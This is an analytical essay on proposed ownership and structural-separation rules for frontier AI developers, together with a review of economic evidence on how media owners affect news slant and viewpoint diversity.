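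The list of goals does not include a wide range of opinions in AI systems, and the bill does not bar the commission from deciding what political content a model may produce. A broad reading of "public safety" could let the commission make some of those decisions.

### One owner in every boardroom

Before the tax, different founders might control two competing developers. Afterwards, each founder could win a shareholder vote only if the fund agreed or did not vote. This check within each company would make a founder's misuse of power less likely. But the same four commissioners, a majority of the seven, could cast half the votes at both companies, which creates a new danger that a few public officials would influence every developer in the same direction.

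The modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which accounts for shared owners, gives a sense of the change. Take two competitors that each have half the market and the share structure in the example above, with different founders and no large shareholder in common. The index is 5,000 before the tax. Afterwards, the fund has half the votes and half the profits in each company, while each founder has 36 percent of the votes and 10 percent of the profits in one of them. If the remaining shareholders are too small to matter, the weight that each company gives to its competitor's profits is:

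(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.357 × 0.1) ≈ 0.875

Each company's effect on the other adds 50 × 50 × 0.875, or about 2,188 points, so the index rises to about 9,375, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly. This calculation assumes shareholders care only about profit. It exaggerates the danger if the commission takes its duty to promote fair competition seriously.

The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates, "or has the effect of coordinating", their competitive conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, since the fund's directors would all have the same goals and tend to vote alike. It compares the arrangement to an interlocking directorate, in which one person serves on the boards of two competitors, which section 8 of the Clayton Act generally prohibits. The comparison has some force because even if the commission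 sent a different person to each board, they would all represent the same shareholder. However, the forum goes too far when it describes common ownership as generally illegal, since index funds lawfully own shares in many competing companies.

The ban on coordination could also hinder the fund's own purpose. Suppose the commission wanted every developer to delay its next model until outside experts had tested it. These companies compete partly on when they release models, so voting for the same delay at each of them would in effect coordinate their conduct. If the ban prevented this, the commission would have to act at one company at a time, and the company that waited would fall behind the others. But it is hard to see what coordination the ban would prevent if it allowed these votes.

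The forum also argues that private directors might change their votes for fear of government retaliation. The government buys AI services and may regulate the companies that sell them, so its directors might control the board with only half the seats. Established companies could also use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out newcomers, or to win public contracts. The forum offers no measurements to support either prediction. But the second is a problem for dispersed control, because a government that owned half of every established developer would lose money when a newcomer took their customers.

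### Separating AI from other businesses

Section 4 of the bill would require the Federal Trade Commission to make each covered company separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. The AI company could not run another kind of business, own or lend to one, or form a joint venture with one. It could not share directors or officers with a company outside AI, and no entity engaged in other business could hold it.

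Alphabet would have to put its search engine and YouTube in one company and its Gemini models in another. SpaceX would have to separate from xAI. But the law would not separate cloud computing for AI from the models, because both count as AI businesses. The company that owned Gemini could also own Google's AI chips and data centres, and could keep renting computing power to Anthropic while competing with it.

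The rule about who may hold an AI company is less clear, because the bill does not define "held". If regulators applied the rule only to parent companies, section 4 would split up conglomerates, but Amazon might keep its 14.6 percent of Anthropic. If they applied it to every shareholding, most of the industry's present investors would have to sell. Amazon would be among them, and so would investment managers and many pension funds, because managing money is also a business outside AI.

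### The Jayapal framework

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October 2026, would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, whereas Sanders's proposal would not separate the two. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the act as a legislative framework, meaning a statement of what a future bill would contain. AI companies could not hold shares in one another, share executives across their boards or make exclusive bundling deals. They also could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.

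Rep. Jayapal's proposal to split AI infrastructure from AI systems is modeled on banking law. After the crash of 1929, Congress separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which deal in securities. At an event on 1 December, Jayapal said that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would have to divest either its infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

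If Amazon kept its data centres, it would have to give up its Nova models. The ban on cross-ownership would presumably end its stake in Anthropic as well. Amazon would then have no competing model to favour when computing power ran short, and no share of Anthropic's profits to weaken its incentive to compete. This would remove one motive for misusing its control over computing power. But Anthropic would still depend on computing power that it could not own, and a supplier's threat to cut off a developer works whether or not the supplier also makes models.

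Under one proposal, every AI company would need a charter, much as banks do, and would have to renew it every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These three directors would be a majority on a board of five but a minority on a board of nine.

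The charter would give elected politicians considerable power over private owners. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that a company could lose its charter for especially serious misconduct. That would restrain a founder whom shareholders could not remove. But a developer whose models had angered the majority in Congress might change the models' answers before its charter came up for renewal. If several developers did this, their models could become more alike despite having separate owners.

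Much of this depends on definitions that Jayapal has not yet given. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not explain what an "AI company" is or how its limits would apply to particular corporate structures. Every developer would have to rent data centres if building one for its own use counts as owning infrastructure. Otherwise, a wealthy developer could avoid the separation by building its own.

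### A public majority on boards

El-Sayed's campaign plan, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm*, supports Sanders's 50 percent public stake and would also fill just over half of the board seats at each frontier developer with directors elected by the public or appointed by public bodies. On a board of nine, five public directors who agreed could replace the chief executive or stop a release without any private director's support. This would give them more control than Sanders's fund, which could only block decisions. Founders would lose control to whoever organised the elections or made the appointments, and the plan does not specify who that would be.

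The plan would also make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta divest their "controlling interests" in frontier AI. It cites Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's ties to OpenAI as reasons, but these may not be controlling interests. Google has no general voting rights at Anthropic, and Microsoft does not appoint OpenAI's board. Under a narrow definition of control, Google would have to give up Gemini, which it built itself, but could keep its shares in Anthropic.

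AI Now addresses such minority stakes more directly in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, which suggests that the government could bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. This would end Nvidia's stakes in several frontier developers and could also affect Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips. AI Now's other options include making large technology companies divest their cloud businesses and keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Divestment alone would not separate cloud from models, since an independent Amazon Web Services could still develop its own models.

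### The request that Google sell its AI investments

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI products that compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic. The department wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to the technology that might replace its search engine.

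Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and its partner, Microsoft. In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing market. It instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome.

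Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping a rich backer, but its argument against a forced sale has merit. Owning a stake gave Google a reason to compete less hard with Anthropic, but Google's money also helped Anthropic compete with everyone else. A forced sale would remove both effects, and the overall result for competition would depend on whether Anthropic could find other investors on similar terms.

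### Public stakes by agreement

The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate with individual companies. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described talks with OpenAI in June, when the details were still unsettled. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company and suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a public fund (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that President Trump told TIME magazine he rejected nationalising AI developers but might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

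The stated purpose is mainly financial, since Trump has talked of the American public as a partner in the industry's profits. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which 5 percent would be worth $70 billion. If the stake were ordinary shares, the government would have too few votes to block anything by itself. The administration's deal with the chipmaker Intel followed this pattern. The government invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the shares and received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in a frontier developer would give the government some control over the company, even without a claim on the profits.

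The government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress did not approve these investments, and Democrats plan to investigate them when they take over in January. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee among companies, which it cannot be if it has invested in some of them. This objection is stronger against selective deals than against the Sanders bill, which would give the government the same fraction of every large competitor.

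On 1 December, the news outlet Semafor reported that Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia as well. He had already influenced the company without one. In November, as Lau and colleagues recount, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to reconsider, and it reinstated Huang within a week.

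## Does a new owner change what a news outlet says?

A newspaper's political slant can come from its audience, when the owner supplies the coverage readers already prefer, or from its owner, when the coverage follows the owner's politics or interests even if that loses some sales. Ownership rules have little effect on slant that comes from the audience, because a new owner who wants to keep the same readers has little reason to change the coverage.

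In 1975 the FCC assumed, on thin evidence, that owners affect what news outlets say. Researchers have since tested this assumption, with results that seem to conflict. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) compared hundreds of American newspapers and found that ownership explained very little of the difference in slant. Researchers who followed individual outlets through a sale found that some new owners changed the coverage considerably.

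### Measuring slant with the language of Congress

Republican and Democratic politicians in the United States often use different words for the same thing, such as the federal tax on the assets of people who have died. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called it the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats called it the "death tax" 35 times and the "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro reasoned that a newspaper's use of such phrases would show which party its reporting resembled.

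They searched the record of Congress's debates for two- and three-word phrases and kept 1,000 that clearly distinguished the parties. For each phrase, they estimated how its frequency in a member's speech, *f*, varied with *y*, George W. Bush's share of the 2004 presidential vote in the member's district or state:

*f* = *a* + *b* × *y*

They then worked backwards from the phrases in a newspaper to the value of *y* that fitted them best, summing over all the phrases:

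*y* = Σ *b*(*f* − *a*) ÷ Σ *b*²

Suppose there were only two phrases. "Death tax" rises from 0 uses per thousand where Bush won no votes to 2 where he won them all, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 2. "Estate tax" falls from 3 to 1, so *a* is 3 and *b* is −2. For a newspaper that uses them 1.2 and 1.8 times per thousand:

*y* = [2 × (1.2 − 0) + (−2) × (1.8 − 3)] ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.6

The paper's language resembles that of a member from a place where Bush won 60 percent of the vote.

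Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated this index for 429 local dailies. They left out Associated Press stories and, where they could, opinion pieces, so the index mostly reflects each paper's own news reporting. They also excluded four national papers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, to compare each paper with the politics of its local market.

### Readers and owners compared

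Newspapers had a financial reason to match their readers' politics. Within a market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in ZIP codes where a larger share of political donations went to Republicans. From these sales, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that the average paper would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The average paper's actual slant, 0.47, was close to the most profitable one, 0.46.

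Newspapers in more Republican areas leaned further right. This might have been because the papers had persuaded their readers, so Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the test using local church attendance, which predicts how people vote but is unlikely to depend on a newspaper's slant. They got about the same result.

Papers with the same owner also had similar slants, with a correlation of 0.29. But newspaper chains tend to own papers in places that are close together and politically similar. After Gentzkow and Shapiro accounted for each paper's state and local vote, the correlation fell to 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero. They found no link between slant and the political donations of newspaper companies or their executives. In three large changes of ownership between 2000 and 2005, they saw no clear sign that the purchased papers' slant moved towards that of the buyer's other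 papers.

Readers' politics explained 22 percent of the variation in measured slant within states, and owners explained 4 percent. Both figures understate the real influence because the slant index is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, only 37 percent of its variation reflected differences in the politics of their constituencies. If the index is equally noisy for newspapers, readers' politics accounts for roughly 60 percent of the real differences in slant (22 ÷ 37) and owners for about 10 percent.

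The owners' share is also uncertain. Its standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with any share from zero to nearly 13 percent. The top of that range would be about a third of the real differences. The study gives strong evidence that readers mattered more than owners did, but weaker evidence that owners did not matter.

### Television stations bought by Sinclair

Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of local US television stations, has a reputation for conservative coverage. It requires its stations to broadcast certain centrally produced segments. In 2017, many of these featured Boris Epshteyn, a former Trump White House official. In September that year, Sinclair finished buying 14 stations from Bonten Media Group, ten of which had their own news programmes.

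In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) measured the effect of the purchase using transcripts from 743 stations between June and December 2017. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change at the purchased stations with that at other stations in the same markets. This removes the influence of events that affected every station, such as that autumn's hurricanes.

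Relative to their rivals, the purchased stations increased national politics' share of airtime by about 3 percentage points, or nearly a minute in a half-hour programme, and reduced local politics' share by about 1.4 points. Martin and McCrain used a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's method to measure slant in the national politics segments, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The purchased stations shifted right by 0.023 relative to their rivals. This would be a small move for a member of Congress, but it is about one standard deviation of slant across local stations.

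The purchased stations moved right only relative to their rivals. Their own average slant barely changed after September, while the rivals' average moved left by 0.021. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that the purchased stations would also have moved left if Sinclair had not bought them. This is plausible because the two groups had followed nearly parallel trends before the sale.

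The change did not clearly give viewers a wider choice. Before the sale, the purchased stations were about 0.012 to the left of their rivals, and afterwards they were about 0.011 to the right, so the gap within each market was about as wide as before. Across the country, the purchased stations became more like the ones Sinclair already owned.

Some of the change may have been due more to costs than to politics. A conglomerate can produce one report on national politics and broadcast it everywhere, while a report on a city council is useful in only one market. Sinclair's new stations increased their coverage of scandals involving President Trump about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, which is hard to explain as an attempt to help him. They did not increase coverage of crime, which might have suited a conservative owner but requires local reporters.

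Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024), in *Media Consolidation*, tested whether other large buyers behave like Sinclair. They examined 216 purchases by the three largest owners of local stations, Sinclair (63), Nexstar (78) and Gray (75). Sinclair cut coverage of local events and politicians by around 10 percent, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant difference. These results are about local coverage, not slant, but they show that large owners do not all change the stations they buy in the same way.

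### French channels under Vincent Bolloré

In 2015, the French billionaire Vincent Bolloré became the main shareholder of Vivendi, which owned the television company Canal Plus Group. In *Hosting Media Bias*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences by counting guests from each political group on 2.1 million French television and radio shows from 2002 to 2020. They classified activists, commentators and intellectuals as well as politicians.

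After Bolloré's takeover, the radical right's share of speaking time on his channels rose by 5.5 percentage points relative to other channels, where its share was 7.6 percent. The increase was larger at his news channel, CNews. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, put the increase there at nearly 15 points between 2013–14, when the share was 7.4 percent, and 2019–20.

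French broadcasting rules were meant to ensure internal pluralism, a balance of political views on each channel. But regulators monitored politicians' speaking time but not that of activists or commentators, according to the University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions*. Cagé and colleagues found a larger shift when they included these other guests, which suggests that channels could use them to get around the rules.

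The French data also show how an owner influences what is broadcast. If a host invites more right-wing guests after moving to a new channel, the channel probably influences the choice. If the host's guests stay the same, the host's own preferences probably matter more. Cagé and colleagues separated the two influences by studying 4,456 hosts who had worked for more than one channel. A later version of the study, *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025), attributes three-quarters of the differences in political coverage to channel- or station-level decisions, and little to the preferences of individual journalists.

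Bolloré changed the guests without replacing every host, because those who stayed adjusted their invitations almost completely to the new editorial line. The takeover lowered the chance that a host would stay by 15 percentage points, from 51 percent, and most of those who left did not reappear on any of the channels and stations in the data. Salary evidence added in the 2025 version shows that the owner paid almost nothing extra for the cooperation of those who remained. Journalists had little bargaining power because their industry was in decline.

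Staff resisted more openly at the *Journal du Dimanche*, a Sunday newspaper that Bolloré acquired later. He appointed an editor who publicly supported the far-right politician Éric Zemmour. The journalists went on strike for forty days in 2023 and around 60 of them then left, according to the International Press Institute, but the editor kept the job. In *How a billionaire mogul pushed France's media to the right* (2025), Index on Censorship says the paper moved from the political centre to the far right. This is the judgment of a group that campaigns for press freedom, not a measurement like those from television.

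### Murdoch and the *Wall Street Journal*

Rupert Murdoch, the owner of an international newspaper and television business, bought the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007. The Pew Research Center (2011) examined the paper's front pages from 2007 to June 2011 and found clear shifts in the subjects they covered. Those years also included a financial crisis and a presidential election, which would have changed the front page under any owner. The paper could also have changed its subjects without changing its slant.

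An owner can change a paper's editorials without changing its reporting, so it also helps to study news and opinion separately. Archer and Clinton (2017), in *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, therefore collected data on both editorials and front-page stories to study Murdoch's purchase of the *Journal*. Gentzkow and Shapiro could not have detected his influence on either, because they excluded the *Journal* from their sample.

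### Why the results differ

The two kinds of study measure different things. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for a political lean shared by an owner's papers after allowing for location. Their method would detect an owner who pushed every paper to the right, but not one who pushed only the most influential paper. If an owner had just one paper, the method could not separate the owner's influence from other differences between papers. It would also miss an owner who intervened only on certain subjects, as Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge. They cite earlier research by Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman, which found that newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the Telecommunications Act of 1996 covered it more favourably.

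A takeover study compares the same outlet before and after a sale, so it can detect a change at a single channel, but it shows only what that particular buyer did. Most earlier research on station purchases concerned Sinclair, a company known for its politics. Other buyers don't necessarily act the same way, as Nexstar and Gray show.

Owners' motives also help to reconcile the findings. An owner who cares only about profit will choose roughly the slant that readers want, and so will the next such owner. One who also cares about politics may accept less profit for a different slant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the lost profit grows with roughly the square of the distance from the most profitable slant. If moving a full standard deviation costs 18 percent of variable profit, moving half as far costs only 4 or 5 percent, which a rich owner with strong opinions could easily afford.

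Competition can make an owner's political and commercial motives harder to tell apart. Few of the newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample had a rival in the same city. A local monopoly sells to people of all opinions, so it has good reason to stay close to the average. Where several channels compete, an owner can aim at one part of the audience instead. A channel that moves to the right of its rivals might lose left-wing viewers but gain right-wing ones, so a right-wing owner's politics and profits could both favour the move.

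For this reason, Bolloré's guest lists alone cannot prove that he put politics before profit. Cagé and colleagues think owners' preferences are the likely explanation, because outlets with the same owner often favour the same political groups. But an owner might have found that one kind of coverage sold well on one channel and repeated it on the others.

### Whether audiences leave

How far owners can impose their views depends on whether the audience stays, because an owner loses money and influence when people switch to a rival. The best evidence comes from American local television, where viewers can change channel for free and usually have several other local news programmes to choose from.

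Few viewers left Sinclair's new stations. In the three months after the purchase, Martin and McCrain estimated a loss of about 600 households per programme relative to rivals, or 2.5 percent of a typical audience, which they could not distinguish from zero. That is far below the 18 percent Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts for a newspaper that moves its slant by one standard deviation, although the two studies use different scales. People also watch local news for weather, sport and crime, so they may put up with political coverage they like less.

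Martin and McCrain suspected that the audience losses would grow, because stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had nearly 30 percent fewer viewers than their local rivals. That now seems less likely, because in the larger study Martin and colleagues found no fall in viewing after Sinclair's purchases and could rule out a drop of more than 2 to 3 percent. The stations Sinclair had owned for longer may already have had small audiences when it bought them.

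Total audience figures don't show whether conservatives replaced liberal viewers who left. But other research has found that people rarely change their news programme, so Martin and McCrain think most viewers stayed and received more conservative coverage. If so, viewers put little pressure on an owner who wants to change the news. They also came across the new views without looking for them, and lost some of the coverage they had before.

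### From a new owner to new content

The takeover studies show that a new owner can make different decisions and that those decisions can change the product, which are the second and third steps of the viewpoint argument. Journalists and audiences did not resist enough to prevent such changes at Sinclair's stations or Bolloré's channels. But the newspaper evidence suggests that many owners have no strong wish to depart from what their audience wants.

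A law can force an owner to sell an outlet, but it usually doesn't determine what the buyer will want from it. A buyer interested only in profit may hardly change the content, while one with strong political views could change it a great deal and might make it more like content that already exists, as Sinclair did. To predict the effect on viewpoint diversity, lawmakers would need to know the buyer's aims and how they differ from those of the other owners in the market.

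The evidence better supports rules that stop one owner from buying many outlets. Such a rule would have kept Sinclair from spreading its centrally produced segments to ten more newsrooms. It protects existing variety, which is easier than creating new variety through a forced sale. But it might also block a buyer like Nexstar, whose purchases increased local coverage.

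## Do more separate owners bring more viewpoints?

Many ownership rules limit how much each owner may hold, regardless of who the owner is. A larger number of separate owners may not give the public more views, although supporters of these rules expect it to. In 1952, the economist Peter Steiner showed that competing radio stations might all broadcast the same kind of programme where a monopolist would offer several kinds.

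Most of the evidence since then concerns radio formats, such as country music or sports talk, or the subjects that newspapers cover. The number of formats in a city can change independently of the range of political views. If a company bought a left-wing and a right-wing talk station and hired right-wing hosts for both, the number of formats would stay the same.

### Steiner's model

Suppose 800 listeners in a town want music and 190 want talk. Advertisers pay stations according to the size of their audience, and stations with the same format share its listeners equally. Each new station picks the format that brings it more listeners:

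| Station | Audience if it plays music | Audience if it offers talk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 190 | Music |
| Second | 400 | 190 | Music |
| Third | 267 | 190 | Music |
| Fourth | 200 | 190 | Music |
| Fifth | 160 | 190 | Talk |

With four independent stations, the talk listeners still have nothing to listen to. A company that owned just two stations would serve them, because two music stations would share the same 800 people, while one music station and one talk station would reach all 990.

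Independent stations start to serve the smaller group once there are more stations than the ratio of the two audiences, here 800 ÷ 190, or about 4.2. If 500 people wanted music and 490 wanted talk, the second station would already choose talk, so common ownership would add nothing.

The advantage of a single owner also depends on what keeps the number of stations low. If a station needs 180 listeners to cover its costs, all five independent stations can survive, so competition eventually brings talk, though it takes five stations to provide what two could. If a station needs 195 listeners, no owner will offer talk, whether they have one station or several. In this model, the case for common ownership is clearest where a shortage of broadcasting licences stops the fifth station from opening.

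Steiner assumes that talk listeners switch off if they can't find talk. If they would listen to music instead, the result reverses. A single music station then attracts all 990 people, so a monopolist gains nothing by adding talk. Independent stations would still eventually offer talk, because once five stations play music, a sixth would attract 165 listeners with music and 190 with talk.

This matters for political news because many people seem willing to accept a second choice, as the small loss of viewers at Sinclair's new stations suggests.

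### The same model with politics

Spitzer's *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* applies Steiner's reasoning to political slant. It imagines a small market with three television stations and 1,000 people, of whom 700 want moderate news, 150 liberal and 150 conservative. People whose preferred slant is available watch ten hours a month, including one hour of other slants if there are any. The rest do not watch.

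Three independent stations would all choose moderate news and receive 2,333 viewer-hours each. A station that switched to conservative news would get nine hours from each of the 150 conservatives and one hour from each of the 700 moderates, or 2,050 in total, so no station has a reason to switch.

Suppose one company owns two of the three stations. If both are moderate, it receives 4,667 viewer-hours. If it makes one of them conservative, that station gets 2,050. The other gets 3,150 from moderates, who divide their time between it and the independent station, and 75 from conservatives sampling it. The total is 5,275, so the company makes the change. Switching to liberal news instead would bring the same total, but either way the other group remains unserved.

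Spitzer concluded that the FCC should normally allow such mergers in small markets. His paper grew out of consulting work for the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade group, but the group did not pay for it. He also described conditions that weaken his case. If viewers readily watch their second choice, the merged company may end one station's reporting instead of giving it a different slant. An owner with extreme politics might give both stations the same slant and accept the loss.

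Even when the model works as Spitzer intended, the new slant depends on a company that also supplies the moderate news. The audience gets more variety, but the number of people who can decide what to broadcast falls from three to two.

### What happened when radio stations merged

In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), Berry and Waldfogel showed why theory alone cannot predict a merger's effect. They placed listeners' tastes on a line from 0 to 1 and worked out where on it profit-seeking owners would put their stations.

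In their first example, two competing stations both locate at the midpoint. After a merger, the owner moves them to ¼ and ¾ so that they stop taking each other's listeners. Profit per station rises by more than 80 percent, and listeners have more choice. In the second example, listeners are less willing to settle for programmes far from their taste, and three independent stations locate at ⅕, ½ and ⅘. A single owner would close the middle station and move the others to ¼ and ¾, which reduces choice. In the third example, running a station costs less, so a newcomer could profitably fill the gap in the middle. The owner therefore moves the two remaining stations closer together, to 0.29 and 0.71, which leaves too little room for a newcomer.

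Berry and Waldfogel used a change in American law to test these possibilities. Before 1996, a company could generally own no more than three or four radio stations in a local market. The Telecommunications Act raised the limit to between five and eight, with the highest limits in the largest markets, and abolished the national limit. Many mergers followed. The number of commercial radio owners later fell 34 percent from its 1996 level, according to a Senate report that Candeub cites.

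Berry and Waldfogel compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997. The average changes per market were:

| Stations received in 1993 | Owners | Stations | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

The markets that lost the most owners gained the fewest stations but the most formats. In the main estimate, the loss of each owner added about 0.15 formats. The average market lost 3.7 owners, so mergers would explain a little over half a format of the average gain of 3.4 formats.

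Even that small effect is uncertain. It disappeared when Berry and Waldfogel accounted for trends from before 1993, and one of their simpler comparisons suggested that mergers had reduced the number of formats. They found more consistently that mergers slowed the opening of new stations and increased the number of formats per station. There is good evidence that having fewer owners did not noticeably reduce the number of formats, but only weak evidence that it increased the number.

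The new formats sometimes differed only slightly from the old ones. Of the 30 most played songs on rock stations, 14 were also in the top 30 on alternative stations, which count as a separate format. Stations with the same owner in the same city had similar but not identical formats 28 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for unrelated stations. This fits the third example, in which an owner crowds its stations together to keep others out.

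*The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (Sweeting, 2010) found that after mergers between music stations that had competed closely, the new owner usually made its stations more different from each other, and their combined audience grew. But those stations also became more like their remaining competitors, so overall variety did not increase. The additional listeners came from other stations in the same format.

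American radio may have had far too many similar stations if only the interests of stations and advertisers count. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel estimated in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* that a planner weighing only those interests would close 50 to 60 percent of the stations in most formats. The estimate leaves out what listeners gain from another station and any value in hearing a different political view.

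National and local limits also affect variety differently. If the owner of a Denver station buys a station in Boston, a listener in Denver still has the same number of local owners to choose from. In an older assessment of the FCC's rules, Besen and Johnson found that the limit on how many stations a national group could own was unlikely to affect diversity in larger markets, and they saw a better case for the local limits. Sinclair's centrally produced segments are a reason for caution about discounting national limits, because they spread the same political coverage to cities that each still had several owners.

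### Newspaper subjects and editorial opinions

Lisa George's *What's Fit to Print* (2007) measured variety by the subjects American daily newspapers assigned reporters to cover between 1993 and 1999. Where ownership became more concentrated, newspapers in the same market overlapped less and together covered more subjects. A company with two neighbouring papers has little reason to send a reporter from each to the same football match.

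A single owner may also see little reason to send two reporters to the same city hall, but this duplication is more valuable. Two reporters can interpret the same budget differently, and one may print an embarrassing detail that the other leaves out. These benefits don't show up in a count of the subjects covered.

Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn measured newspapers' political opinions directly in *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation* (2009). They collected more than 1,600 positions that 25 leading American newspapers took in editorials between 1988 and 2004, and used them to track how the papers' views changed during five mergers and acquisitions. Some papers' positions moved closer together, others moved apart, and some hardly changed. This shows that newspapers don't always grow more alike when they come under common ownership. But five deals are too few to show which outcome is most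 common, and editorials may change when news reporting does not.

### Rival newspapers in 1924

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) ran a larger test of political variety in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*. They studied 1,338 American daily newspapers from 1924, when many towns had several dailies and most papers had declared support for a party. They used party affiliation to measure political content, because papers of the period generally followed their party's line. Party affiliation is a much closer measure of viewpoint than radio format, though it misses disagreements within a party.

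Of the 338 towns in the data with more than one daily, 54 percent had at least one Republican and one Democratic paper. Readers preferred papers that shared their politics. Where a town's Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher, the circulation of Republican papers relative to Democratic ones was about 10 percent higher.

The second newspaper in a town was Republican 48 percent of the time when the first was Democratic, and 51 percent of the time when the first was Republican. These similar rates don't show that newspapers ignored their rivals' politics, because a town whose first paper was Republican probably had many Republican readers, who would have encouraged the second paper to be Republican too.

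To estimate that influence, Gentzkow and colleagues looked at the second paper in a similar-sized town 100 to 400 kilometres away in the same state. Such towns tended to have similar politics, but their papers did not compete for readers. The second paper was Republican 31 percent of the time if the first town's original paper was Democratic, and 64 percent if that paper was Republican. This 33-point gap almost vanished between papers that did compete, which suggests that papers chose different parties to avoid competing for the same readers.

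James Scripps, a newspaper owner, said in 1879 that there was never room for a second paper exactly like the first, though a Democratic paper might succeed where there was already a Republican one. His brother E. W. Scripps owned a chain of officially independent papers that stressed Republican ideas in towns with established Democratic papers and Democratic ideas where Republicans dominated. One owner could therefore supply different views in different towns if that sold papers.

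### Simulating ownership rules and subsidies

Gentzkow and colleagues then built a mathematical model of the decisions of readers, advertisers and newspapers, and fitted it to the 1924 data. In the basic simulation, 143 towns had papers from both parties. When each paper chose its party as if it had no competitors, with the number of papers unchanged, only 68 towns did. When each paper instead assumed that local readers were evenly divided between the parties, 211 did. In the model, competition roughly doubled the number of towns with papers from both parties, while the wish to please the local majority reduced it.

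They also simulated several policies, allowing the number of newspapers to change:

| Policy | Towns with two or more dailies | Towns with papers from both parties | Households reading both parties' papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 256 | 143 | 2.9% |
| One owner for all papers in a town | 126 | 62 | 1.1% |
| Joint operating agreements | 415 | 238 | 3.9% |
| Subsidy for each copy sold | 1,253 | 704 | 13.3% |

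When one owner held all of a town's papers, variety fell mainly because the owner ran fewer of them. Among towns that still had more than one paper, about half had papers from both parties, a share not much lower than before. The owner had Steiner's incentive to make its papers different. But the model also assumed that anything besides readers' tastes that drew the owner to one party would affect all its papers equally, which pushed them towards the same party.

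This result supports preventing a complete local monopoly. It provides much less evidence about a cap that stops a company from buying its third newspaper in a city with ten, because the simulation gave one owner the exclusive right to publish in each town.

A joint operating agreement lets newspapers set prices and sell advertising together while keeping separate newsrooms. American papers began making these agreements in 1933, and Congress exempted them from competition law in 1970. In the simulation, papers that stopped competing for advertisers earned more from each reader, so more towns could support several papers. Agreements that covered only subscription prices made papers more expensive, which reduced the share of households reading both political parties' papers from 2.9 to 2.1 percent.

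Advertisers paid for the added variety. The size of the gain also depended on the assumptions. When Gentzkow and colleagues assumed that 25 percent fewer readers read more than one paper, joint operating agreements barely increased the share of households reading both sides. Still, the result shows that economic competition and editorial independence can be separate goals. Strictly enforcing competition may leave too little revenue to support several newsrooms.

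The subsidy had by far the largest effect. The most beneficial amount averaged $4 a year per subscription, about half the cost of printing and delivering the paper. Cheap postage in 1924 covered about 12 percent of that cost. The subsidy paid for more newspapers with no conditions on their ownership or content, although a real government might be tempted to add some.

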